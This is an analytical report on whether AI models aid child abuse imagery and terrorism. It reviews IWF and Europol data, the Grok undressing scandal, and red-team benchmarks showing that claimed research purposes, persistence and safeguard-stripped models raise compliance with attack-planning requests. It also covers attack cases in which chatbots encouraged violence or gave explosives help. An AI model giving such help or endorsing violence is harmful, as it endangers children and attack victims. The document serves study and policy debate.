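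These counts are a poor guide to trends. Some creators make large sets of images of the same child, so a single prolific offender could noticeably change a year's total. The counts are also probably too low. Analysts record an item as AI-made only when its source or the file's data shows this, so they will count some convincing fakes as photographs. They also can't see what offenders keep offline or exchange over encrypted networks. The true share of stills is probably above 1%, but nobody knows by how much.

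The AI-made material is also more severe. Analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other videos. For stills, it was 23% of AI images and 15% of others. Many of the pictures involve real children. Offenders adapt their models using photographs of known victims, so a survivor whose abuse ended years ago can appear in new abuse images.

Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the *Science* paper on marginal risk, told Tech Brew in 2024 that abuse images and intimate images made without consent "stand alone" in how strong the evidence is that open models add risk (*Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*). He put voice-cloning scams in the middle and thought the evidence on biological weapons was much weaker. He did not rank grooming messages or advice on conventional attacks.

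One of Bommasani's reasons was a statistic he recalled from the charity, that the volume of CSAM online had risen about tenfold in a year or so. If AI had caused that rise, about nine images in ten would be AI-made, but the charity's figure for 2025 is one in a hundred. He may have meant that AI-made material alone had risen tenfold. His other reason is stronger. Police trying to rescue children have to work out which images show a real child, and even a few convincing fakes slow this down.

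### Why offenders prefer open models

The Internet Watch Foundation calls open models the "tool of choice" for making child abuse images. Its analysts found users of dark-web forums warning one another against cloud services, including the image tool of xAI's chatbot Grok. Some forums ban members who try to use such services. The users fear that the company will keep records and that someone could trace them. The charity cites an estimate that open models are several months behind the best commercial ones, so these offenders accept somewhat worse pictures in exchange for privacy.

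Europol (2026) describes the same pattern in a technical report that the Council of the EU circulated to national delegations in March. The models most popular with these offenders are open ones, which they adapt because the released versions are not suited to the purpose. Beginners and people with weak computers still use one model from 2022. A forum devoted entirely to AI-made abuse material had more than 165,000 registered accounts, though one person may hold several. Its rules forbid members to ask for online generators. Skilled members write guides for the others, so most users need little expertise.

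Europol attributes the rapid development of this material primarily to improvements in open base models. This is probably the most useful finding on images for opponents of open release, because it implies that developers who publish better models also give offenders better tools. The jump in video may be an example, since an open video model is among those gaining popularity. But the continued use of the 2022 model shows that an old release can meet many offenders' needs for years, and withholding new models would not take it away from them.

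Both organisations were watching dark-web forums, whose members presumably care more about anonymity than most offenders do. Less careful offenders use online services. Most of NCMEC's 30,000 reports of people trying to generate CSAM from uploaded files must come from these services, since nobody else would have seen the attempts. The charity also describes many websites that have no safeguards and require no skill. Organised communities' preference for open models is well documented, but it may not extend to everyone who makes these images.

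In one sentence, Europol's report also lists the use of language models for role-play and stories, along with the creation of "material or chat that support the sextortion of minors". It gives no cases or figures for this, but it is a small piece of evidence that offenders are turning to AI for extortion, which seemed the most likely way for language models to multiply the number of victims.

### Grok and other closed models

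Closed models have contributed to the problem too. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many had it undress them. The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images it made comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. The centre used AI to help analyse 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made, then extrapolated (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). It estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The figure for children would rest on only about 100 images in the sample. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

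*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all 23,000 images CSAM. The estimate doesn't support this, because a picture can sexualise a child without meeting the legal definition. The Internet Watch Foundation applied the British legal test to 16 images that a forum user said he had made with Grok. Three were criminal, all in the least severe category, and the charity could not confirm that Grok had made them. So the 23,000 isn't directly comparable with the charity's 8,029. But if even a tenth of the 23,000 were criminal, Grok, a closed service, produced about half as many illegal stills in 11 days as the charity's analysts found from all AI tools in 2025.

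Closed models are safer only if the operator uses its control over them. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that X had filed three annual risk assessments under EU law without mentioning Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

Once the scandal broke, however, regulators had a company to hold responsible. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and X restricted the feature two days later. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people, and the European Commission's investigation was still open in December. But no regulator could have secured even this partial restriction on copies of a model on private computers.

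Some offenders, mentioned in the section on grooming, got technical help with open image models from closed chatbots. They hid their purpose from these services, which expressly prohibit it. Withholding the weights of language models would have made no difference to them.

### From images to text

Image models suit offenders for at least three reasons:

1. The output is itself the crime.
2. The crime needs no response from a victim.
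3. Small models running on an ordinary computer are good enough.

In Britain it is illegal to create or possess a realistic child abuse image, whether it came from a camera or a model, so the offence is complete once the image is generated. British law also prohibits some text in itself, such as manuals on sexually abusing children. But an offender must still send a grooming message or act on attack advice before it can hurt anyone, and he may fail, lose his nerve or be caught.

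Abuse images circulate, so analysts can find and count them, whereas a grooming message drafted by a model looks like any other message. Bommasani told Tech Brew that, with misuse in general, one may see that something is happening without being able to tell whether AI was involved. The shortage of recorded AI-assisted grooming cases is therefore less reassuring than a shortage of abuse images would be, though it isn't evidence that unrecorded cases exist.

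Most of these images are also seen only by the offender and people who share his interests. He can see at once whether a picture has failed and try again, so a model that gets it right half the time is still very useful to him. A groomer who says the wrong thing may lose contact with the child or be reported. Someone planning an attack may not discover that the advice was wrong until the attack fails, and a novice would struggle to check it beforehand, so an equally unreliable model might be worse than useless for that purpose.

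Extortion is an exception, because the offender uses a picture to get a response. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has heard from girls whose photographs extortionists had altered to make them appear naked. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say*, British children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 that included sexual images of themselves they believed were faked, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. Classmates may have made some of the fakes, since children use these tools against one another. But an extortionist uses the picture itself as the threat, so he may not need especially persuasive messages.

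The third reason, that small models are good enough, probably holds for grooming messages, since translating a sentence or imitating a teenager's style doesn't seem to require a frontier model. It is less clear whether small models are good enough for attack advice, where errors matter more. Harris's student could run a stripped language model on a laptop in 2023, but its answers were not fully coherent. Small models have improved since then, so the anecdote doesn't show what they can do now.

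This part of the analogy is a problem for people who want to withhold frontier models. If small models are enough for a groomer, he can already download one, and withholding the next large model would hardly hinder him. Supporters of withholding could point to video, where newer models let offenders do something that older ones could not. They would then need to name a comparable text task that matters to groomers or attackers and that only the most capable models can do, and the evidence on images doesn't provide an example.

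A request for an abuse image also incriminates the offender, so he has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records. A request to translate a friendly message looks like millions of innocent ones, and the romance scammers interviewed by Gressel and colleagues used ChatGPT every day without needing an open model. A groomer could presumably do the same for much of what he writes. Some questions about an attack would be as incriminating as a request for an abuse image, and a private copy of a model would protect a would-be attacker who asked them just as it protects people who make images.

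This section has so far treated image models and language models as separate products, which is becoming less accurate. The Internet Watch Foundation notes that a single system may now handle text, images, audio and video. If a developer publishes the weights of a general-purpose model that can make realistic pictures, the evidence on abuse images applies directly to that model, even if the analogy between images and text proves weak.

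## Tests of whether chatbots help plan attacks

Jonathan Hall, a barrister, is Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, whose job is to examine how the terrorism laws are working and report to Parliament. In July 2025 he published *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), which takes AI as its main theme. Hall surveyed the risks as a lawyer and ran no systematic tests, but his list of harms shows how small a part of the subject attack planning is. It has seven categories:

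1. Propaganda productivity: making and translating more material with fewer people.
2. Propaganda innovation: new kinds of material, such as racist games or fake videos of dead leaders.
3. Chatbot radicalisation: private conversations that feed a user's violent ideas.
4. Attack facilitation: research and advice for someone planning an attack.
5. Attack innovation: new methods, such as biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks.
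6. Moderation evasion: getting propaganda past the filters of online platforms.
7. Social degradation: disinformation that makes violence more likely in the long run.

The terrorist scenario is a case of attack facilitation. Hall calls it "an open question" how much practical help current AI can provide. In principle, a chatbot could research targets and make complicated instructions easier to follow. He expects any gains to be "incremental rather than dramatic" and to matter most to people acting alone, who might otherwise need to find an expert.

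Hall also gives reasons for doubt. Models make things up, and getting round their safeguards takes time. He adds that fear of detection may keep terrorists from consulting online models until offline ones are readily available. But offline models were already easy to get when he published. Harris's student had put one with its safeguards removed on a laptop two years earlier, and people who make abuse images preferred open models for their privacy. Hall's report therefore gives some support to opponents of open release, because a downloaded model removes the fear of being watched that he treats as a deterrent. His point about made-up answers supports those in favour of open release, since models small enough for a laptop generally make more mistakes than the large ones behind commercial services.

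Hall acknowledged that he knew of only one case, in Britain or anywhere else, in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack. The user was Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen. In the exchange Hall quotes, the chatbot approved of Chail's purpose but gave him no advice on achieving it. That is closer to radicalisation, which Hall considers the hardest of the seven problems. A year later, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, counted more than 30 public cases in which AI had given operational help, in a press release titled *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The next section examines such cases.

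### Hall and the sceptics

Hall argues that lawmakers should face the risk from AI now, because the internet changed terrorism years before legislation caught up. The sceptics' case, which he sets out himself and calls plausible, is that terrorists will exploit AI as they have exploited vans, that Parliament shouldn't extend the law to deal with "purely theoretical use cases", and that the absence of AI-enabled attacks might even mean the whole issue is "overblown".

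Some terrorism scholars were still making a similar case in 2026, arguing that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient rather than transforming what they do, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible and simple tools. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a stripped model on a private computer is also cheap and simple, and that nobody monitors its use. His argument is stronger for small models than for frontier ones. As Hadley acknowledges, the largest open models need far more computing power than anyone has at home, so someone would first have to offer a stripped copy as an online service.

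Hall's report gives little support to the view that developers should withhold weights. He concludes that terrorism law should not punish a developer for releasing a general-purpose model without adequate safeguards, because the release is too remote from any eventual attack. He thinks the same of making such a model available online, though he would consider covering that under online safety duties. His concern is with models deliberately built or adapted to produce terrorist content.

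### How the benchmark worked

Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026, is the most detailed test of what information models will give someone planning an attack. The organisation paid for the work itself, so no AI company could influence the results by funding it. But it offers to help developers with testing, so it has an interest in their taking the problem seriously.

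Its staff drew up a list of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism (151 according to the press release) and tested 26 of them on 27 models. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight and four were closed. Their developers were in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Two of the open-weight models were stripped versions that third parties had made and shared.

The testers worded their requests in three ways: the user said he wanted to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. They asked no follow-up questions and did not try again if the model refused.

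This produced nearly 2,500 answers, or about 92 per model. If every model received every request in all three wordings, there were only about 30 different requests, little more than one for each type of misuse. That is enough to expose gaps in the models' safeguards, but it is weak evidence for comparing topics or ranking models with similar scores.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Full refusals | 57% |
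| Hedged compliance | 15% |
| Answers giving usable help | about a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be doing research | 42% |
| Compliance by the two stripped models | 89% and 100% |

The first three rows cover all the answers. "Usable" meant more help than a person could easily have found by searching the web, a comparison relevant to premise 2. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) gives the usable share more exactly as 32%. As 43% of answers were not full refusals, presumably about a quarter of that group contained little of use.

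*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), misreports the main result. It says that a third of the models gave helpful answers, but the figure is a third of the answers. A third of the models would suggest that the other two thirds are safe, when most models could have given helpful answers to some requests and refused others.

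Hedged compliance, which *CAREBench* also found, can make a refusal rate misleading. A grader who looked only at how each answer began might have reported a rate as high as 72%.

### The effect of a stated purpose

Claiming to be a researcher raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content of the request stayed the same. The 17% overstates how often ordinary models complied, because the two stripped models, about 7% of the sample, complied with almost everything and account for about seven of the 17 percentage points. If every model received the same number of requests and the stated purpose made little difference to the stripped ones, the other 25 models complied about 11% of the time when the user announced a harmful purpose and about 38% when he claimed to be doing research. Excluding the stripped models could also lower the share of usable answers from 32% to about 27%.

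Most of the models with working safeguards therefore refused people who said they meant harm. Real terrorists have no reason to say this, so the higher figure is more relevant to the scenario.

A developer can't necessarily train the difference away. Historians, journalists and police trainers have good reasons to ask about terrorism, and a model that treated them all as suspects would be much less useful to them. The model can't check who is asking. The operator of a closed model could verify researchers' identities before relaxing its rules for them, but the developer of an open-weight model can't control who uses a downloaded copy.

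The safeguards were also uneven across topics. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives and other edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and about having AI agents plan or carry out tasks. Tech Against Terrorism infers that developers trained refusals for the questions they expected. Some refusal rates may also be low because the subjects have many lawful uses, though that can't excuse the poor result on chemical weapons. People buy guns legally in several countries, and most questions about avoiding surveillance come from people who aren't terrorists.

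### Open and closed models

Tech Against Terrorism reported that "open versus closed was not the dividing line." Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest. MiniMax, from China, came close behind. The two stripped models ranked lowest, along with two from the French company Mistral. *CAREBench* found something similar for child exploitation, where the open-weight Kimi K2 failed about as often as two well-known closed models.

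Four closed models are too few for a precise comparison, but the finding is believable, because a developer can train refusals carefully or carelessly before deciding whether to publish the weights. At least some open-weight models are released with refusals no weaker than those of closed models.

The finding is much less relevant to premise 3, which concerns what happens after publication. Falcon3 ranked well with its refusals intact, which doesn't show how a copy without them would behave. The 89% and 100% figures are better evidence of that, though they come from only two models.

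A test made of single questions also misses much of the difference between a closed service and a downloaded model. The operator of a closed service can notice that a user keeps asking about the same subject and close the account, but a single question gives the operator little to notice. The benchmark therefore measured trained refusals but hardly tested monitoring and account bans.

Rankings like this one can also make a weak model look better than it is, because a model that knows little about a subject may fail to give usable help even when it agrees to. Hadley wants future tests to score willingness and uplift separately, since a model that agrees to help but answers badly needs a different remedy from one that refuses reliably. The distinction matters particularly for stripped models, because removing the refusals can also make the answers worse.

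Hadley thinks releasing open-weight models could be catastrophic if others can remove the safeguards from them, because nobody can recall the models. But he does not accept the conclusion of the five-premise argument. "We are not arguing for a ban on open models," he said when the benchmark came out. He would rather change how people distribute models and how developers evaluate them before release.

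### Chatbots as the public uses them

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which produced the estimate of Grok's sexualised images, worked with CNN to test whether chatbots would help users plan violent attacks. The researchers created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and ran 18 scenarios on ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, bombings of religious targets and assassinations, according to the centre's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*.

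ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the researchers planted clues to the supposed boy's motives, such as racist or antisemitic remarks. Eight of the ten chatbots still helped in more than half of their answers. Perplexity, an AI search service, helped in every answer, and Meta AI in 97%.

Claude, the best performer in this test, refused in 68% of cases and Snapchat's My AI in 54%, according to SOFX, a defence news site. Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its answers, which means that in at least 8% it argued against violence without refusing the request.

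Gizmodo found the results alarming but "limited in their scope and statistical rigor". With 18 scenarios, small differences between chatbots mean little, but the gap between Perplexity and Claude is much too large to dismiss.

The 100% for Perplexity is compatible with the benchmark's figure of about a third, because the two tests measured different things. The centre tested whether a chatbot would connect an ominous remark with the request that accompanied it. An answer could fail that test by supplying information that anyone could look up, such as the location of a public building. Similarly, a shop assistant might reasonably refuse to sell a kitchen knife to a customer who has just threatened someone, even though the knife is no more dangerous than the others in the shop. The benchmark measured whether the answer went beyond what a web search would provide.

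All ten chatbots were online services whose operators could have intervened. Meta and DeepSeek have published the weights of some of their models, but the testers used the companies' own chatbots. The results therefore show operators failing to use the control that supposedly makes closed models safer, as xAI also failed to do with Grok. The closed chatbots failed even though their weights had not been published, so withholding weights would not fix them.

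### An early test from 2023

Researchers in Israel ran a similar test in July and August 2023 and published it in January 2024. They collected 2,250 answers from five chatbots, all online services, and counted half as successes. Their definition of success was generous, since an answer qualified if it responded to the request and stayed on the subject, however vague it was.

Success rates also varied widely between the five topics. Requests for polarising or emotional content succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 30% for attack planning and 21% for recruitment. Each topic had only two requests, one direct and one indirect. The similarity between the 30% for attack planning and the benchmark's one third isn't good evidence that safeguards have failed to improve in three years, because the Israeli team counted relevant answers, while Tech Against Terrorism counted answers that it judged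 usable, and the two tested different models.

The 2023 finding that products running on the same model can have very different success rates has held up better. Three of the five products ran on GPT-4, yet the rates were 38% for ChatGPT, 54% for an app called Nova and 75% for Perplexity. The researchers had included Nova and Perplexity partly to see whether different companies enforced different standards on the same model, and the companies apparently did. Perplexity was the most compliant product in 2023 and again in the test with CNN.

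### Whether the figures are lower bounds

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results "a deliberately conservative floor" and adds that "the real-world risk is higher". It gives three reasons: it asked single questions, asked them only in English, and covered only 26 of the misuses on its list.

The first reason is mostly sound. A real user can rephrase a question or press for more detail, and wording alone can change the response considerably, as the effect of claiming to do research shows. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that in May, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in less than half a day. So Claude's good ranking doesn't mean it resists a persistent user.

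In the 2023 test, requests that used published methods for getting round safeguards succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 49% for those that didn't. On attack planning, the methods reduced success. But those were older models, and a user whose first attempt fails can try something else. On a closed service, each attempt gives the operator another chance to notice him. A stripped model has almost no safeguards left to get round, so persistence would add little to compliance rates of 89% and 100%.

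Testing only in English may make the figures too low, if models refuse less reliably in other languages. That is plausible, but a test in English can't establish it.

The third reason doesn't show that the average is too low. Testing only 26 of the 152 misuses makes the average uncertain, but the other 126 could include subjects on which models refuse more often. The choice of models adds to the uncertainty, because 23 of the 27 were open-weight and each counted equally regardless of how many people used it. The average therefore isn't the chance that a typical terrorist would get help. Someone who looked for the most compliant model would get help more often than the average, while someone who used only Claude would probably get it less often.

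A larger run followed in October. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to each of more than 130 models, and that three in five failed. A model failed if it gave a single complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100. This is a strict standard, since a model that gave such an answer to one request in 200 would have about a 63% chance of failing if it received 200 requests. The strictness is defensible because one good answer might be all an attacker needs, but the failure rate can't be compared with the earlier figure of a third of answers. The two in five models that passed gave no complete answers of that kind, so developers can evidently do better than most of them have.

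Other researchers are replacing single questions with simulated conversations. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes the method, which the organisation developed with the Christchurch Call Foundation, a body that grew out of the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the foundation has tested 11 chatbots with the resulting benchmark, Elevate. Elevate measures the risk of radicalisation, which troubled Hall most, but doesn't show how well a chatbot would advise someone who had already decided to attack.

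Developers' own published tests add little. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026) looked at system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism among the kinds of disallowed content the company tests for, and Anthropic mentions extremism as a scenario in its tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither company defines the term, so outsiders can't tell how much of the benchmark's subject matter these tests cover.

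### Whether the answers would help

The bigger problem with treating the figures as a minimum is that these tests assess only the text. Tech Against Terrorism considered technical accuracy for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, which the 2023 researchers did not. But a novice with accurate instructions may still fail, because they may not know which steps matter or may be unable to get the materials. According to Annex B, physical supply chains would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks, and a chatbot's answer does not remove it.

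Researchers cannot ethically have volunteers carry out attack plans, so some uncertainty is unavoidable. They could compare how people with and without a model do on a harmless task of similar difficulty, or ask experienced investigators to judge whole plans. Either would be better evidence of practical help than one graded answer.

The gap matters less for some attacks than for others. A knife attack requires almost no technical knowledge, so a lack of advice can hardly be what stops most people from committing one. Bomb-making requires much more, so either a good answer or a wrong one could matter. Explosives were the most-refused topic in the benchmark, which means the safeguards were strongest on at least one subject where expert help might make a difference. A model stripped of its safeguards would lack that protection.

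The tests alone only partly establish premise 1 for terrorism. Many models will answer a would-be attacker who gives an innocent reason for asking, and a stripped model will probably answer him whatever he says. Some of those answers would probably save him time or correct his mistakes. The tests don't show how often they would make a plan succeed that would otherwise have failed. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI might give an attacker more information faster but was unlikely to make the attack itself more "successful", because success depends on many things. That is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement, but none of these tests contradicts it.

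## Attacks and plots in which a chatbot was used

Several attackers consulted a chatbot before they acted, and police, prosecutors and courts have described some of their questions. These accounts are the most direct evidence of how people who meant to kill used the answers.

*Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) lists five such cases from 2025: a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police, and attacks in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Finland. The last three happened before Hall published his report in July 2025, so his statement that he knew of only one such case was already out of date.

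### What the tracker counts

Tech Against Terrorism tracks public cases in which AI "acted as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism ...". By July 2026 its tracker contained more than 30 incidents, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The quotation is from the launch announcement for the organisation's benchmark, reproduced in *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), a notice from the German crime-prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag.

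The definition presumably leaves out people who used AI only for propaganda, which DW describes as extremist groups' main use of it over the past three or four years. But "mass violence" can include a school shooter with no political cause, whom most countries' laws would not treat as a terrorist. The announcement also sets no standard of proof, so a case might rest on a judge's findings or on a remark at a police press conference.

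The 70 deaths occurred in these cases, but a count of incidents can't show that a model was to blame for any of them. That would require evidence that the attack would have failed, or killed fewer people, without the model's help. Eleven people died in the five cases discussed below: three attackers and eight victims of one shooting in Canada. The man who died in Las Vegas shot himself just before his vehicle exploded, so nothing a chatbot told him about explosives killed him. It is unclear whether the tracker includes his death, but any method that adds up the deaths in each case would.

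Broekaert and Webber (2025) used their own database of 2025 plots and attacks for *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*. They found that people used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, to make pictures of the attack they had in mind, and to refine their plans in conversation.

There is no shared system for gathering and checking these cases. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, wants AI companies, platforms and governments to build one together. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that anyone can submit reports to, illustrates the problem. Its entry on the Finnish school stabbing, *Incident 1489* (AI Incident Database, 2026), dates from almost a year after the attack. The catalogue's automatic classifier filed the stabbing under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", so anyone who counted cases by category would have missed it.

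Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) records 45 terrorist attacks and 486 terrorism arrests in the EU in 2025. Most of the attacks and plots involved people acting alone or in small groups, with fairly simple methods. The tracker's 30 or so known cases are few compared with the amount of terrorism that police deal with, though an exact ratio would be meaningless because the tracker covers a longer period, more countries and more kinds of violence.

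### Five cases

The evidence for these five cases ranges from a judge's findings to allegations in lawsuits. They are among the best known and may not be typical.

| Attack | What the attacker used | Kind of help | Did the company notice beforehand? | Terrorism in law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | Replika, a closed companion app | Mostly encouragement | No sign that it did | No: treason, weapon and threat offences |
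| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT, closed | Quantities, suppliers, anonymity | No sign that it did | No prosecution, and no clear ideological motive |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | An unnamed AI chat application | Information about explosives | Unknown | Yes: a terrorism charge against the alleged supplier |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | ChatGPT, by the attacker's own account | Anatomy, past attacks, police procedures, concealment | Unknown | No: attempted murder |
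| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | ChatGPT, closed | Allegedly planning and emotional support | Yes, about eight months before | No known terrorism finding |

**Windsor.** Chail had decided to kill the Queen and ordered his crossbow before he spoke to a chatbot. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), he formed the plan early in 2021 and applied for police and military jobs partly to get near the royal family. He ordered the crossbow on 9 November. He joined Replika on 2 December and created a companion he called Sarai.

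Chail and the chatbot then exchanged about 5,000 messages, or more than 200 a day, according to *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026). Chail asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot replied that this would be all right. He also wrote in his journal that it had told him the target would be at a castle. These exchanges are the closest the judge's account comes to operational advice, and Chail could have found the same information in a newspaper, since the press reports where the royal family spends Christmas.

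The chatbot's encouragement may have mattered more. A psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution thought its supportive replies might have strengthened Chail's intentions, and a psychiatrist who treated him thought his loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to them. But the chatbot had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave himself up, and the judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

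Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by the day of the attempt, but that the idea of killing the Queen came before his illness. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in hospital, for an offence under the Treason Act 1842 and two other offences. None of the three was a terrorism offence, and Chail had written, "I am not a terrorist, I am an assassin".

**Las Vegas.** Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel on New Year's Day 2025. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself. The local sheriff called this a "game changer" and said it was the first US case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a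 particular device.

OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given Livelsberger information already public on the internet, along with warnings. The company had an interest in saying so, but it is easy to believe, since fireworks are openly advertised and a Special Forces soldier probably knew more about explosives than most people. Investigators described the device as crude, according to OPB's *The soldier who died in Cybertruck explosion* (2025), and the vehicle's steel sides absorbed much of the blast. Police were not sure what had set off the device. ChatGPT may have saved Livelsberger some time, but there is little sign that it gave him an ability he lacked.

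His motive is still unclear. The FBI thought the explosion was probably a suicide by a man with post-traumatic stress disorder and personal grievances, and had no definite evidence of an ideological motive. Fox News reports that the police's 78-page final account added few details and that the government had classified the manifesto on his phone.

**Palm Springs.** Technical knowledge mattered most in this case, because the bomb worked. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus drove the bomb to a fertility clinic in California, where the explosion killed him, injured others and destroyed the building. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application show that he researched powerful explosives in January.

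Three days after that research, a man named Daniel Park came to stay with Bartkus for two weeks. Prosecutors allege that Park had already sent him about 180 pounds of explosive precursors, that the two ran experiments in the garage, and that Park paid for another 90 pounds days before the bombing. Park also had his own notes on explosives, including a recipe that an official compared to the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). If the allegations are true, Bartkus had a human partner who provided the materials and probably much of the knowledge. There is no way to tell how much the chatbot's answers added.

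The Justice Department does not name the application. It could have been a well-known closed service, a small company's app built on an open-weight model, or even software on Bartkus's own computer. Prosecutors brought a terrorism charge in only this one of the five cases, charging Park with providing material support to terrorists. Officials described the bombing as domestic terrorism.

**Pirkkala.** A 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at a Finnish school on 20 May 2025. All three survived. He had emailed a manifesto to a newspaper shortly before the attack. Baumgartner (2025), in *AI at the Centre*, takes his deliberate choice of girls as clear evidence of misogyny.

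Accounts of his use of ChatGPT differ. Solea (2025), in *Prompted to Harm*, reports that he allegedly wrote the manifesto with its help. According to the AI Incident Database, the manifesto claimed that he had used it to plan the attack. A year later, Varga states as fact that he used ChatGPT for six months to help plan it. The police evidence is firmer, though less specific about the product. MCAC's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*, a Maryland intelligence centre's summary of a Finnish news report, mentions hundreds of searches using AI on human anatomy, school shootings, police procedures, concealing evidence and writing manifestos.

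An encyclopaedia and a search engine would have answered many of these questions, and a stabbing requires little technical knowledge. The number of searches is more striking than their content, because it suggests someone rehearsing an attack for months. A company watching the account could perhaps have noticed. The court convicted him of three attempted murders but imposed no punishment, because a psychiatric evaluation had found him not criminally responsible. He went into compulsory psychiatric treatment instead. According to a report of the verdict in the AI Incident Database, the court believed he wanted to kill the girls and become famous.

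**Tumbler Ridge.** This is the only one of the five cases in which the company is known to have noticed the user's activity beforehand. Varga, relying on news reports and lawsuits, writes that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the future shooter's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". Several employees allegedly recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided that the conversations did not show an imminent and credible risk, and closed the account without telling the police. The user opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in British Columbia, five of them students at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, before killing herself.

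OpenAI's chief executive has apologised to the town, and the company says that under its current rules it would refer such an account to the police. ChatGPT's contribution to the attack itself is much less clear. The lawsuits allege that it built up a detailed profile of the shooter over months and expressed empathy with her grievances, and one calls it a "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally". No court has yet ruled on these claims. They describe emotional support more than technical advice, which makes the case more like Chail's than like the bombings.

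Varga uses these cases to argue that chatbots can radicalise people by agreeing with them, and that counterterrorism officials can't see it happening. He concedes that the evidence doesn't prove a single causal pathway. He has a commercial interest in the problem, because he founded a company that makes software for monitoring conversations with AI. Allen was more cautious. In December 2025 he counted Chail's as the only confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped a person radicalise himself towards political violence.

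### Other attacks and armed groups

Prosecutors have made similar allegations about an earlier attack in Switzerland. In October 2024 a 23-year-old student stabbed and seriously injured three five-year-old boys in Zürich. According to the AI Incident Database, he had reportedly asked ChatGPT about anatomy, where and when to find children, and the consequences of killing people at random. The attacker again used a knife, and it is hard to see how he could have needed the answers. Digital Public Square mentions another attack, in Florida, that the perpetrator may have used AI to plan.

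The strongest claim that AI has made anyone better at killing concerns Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist insurgent group. Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher, drew on interviews with dozens of its former members. According to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, they said that the group and its offshoot, the Islamic State West Africa Province, had used AI since 2023 for advice on captured weapons, drone-delivered explosives and raids. One former fighter said his side had learned from AI-assisted analysis to attack in smaller, better-coordinated units.

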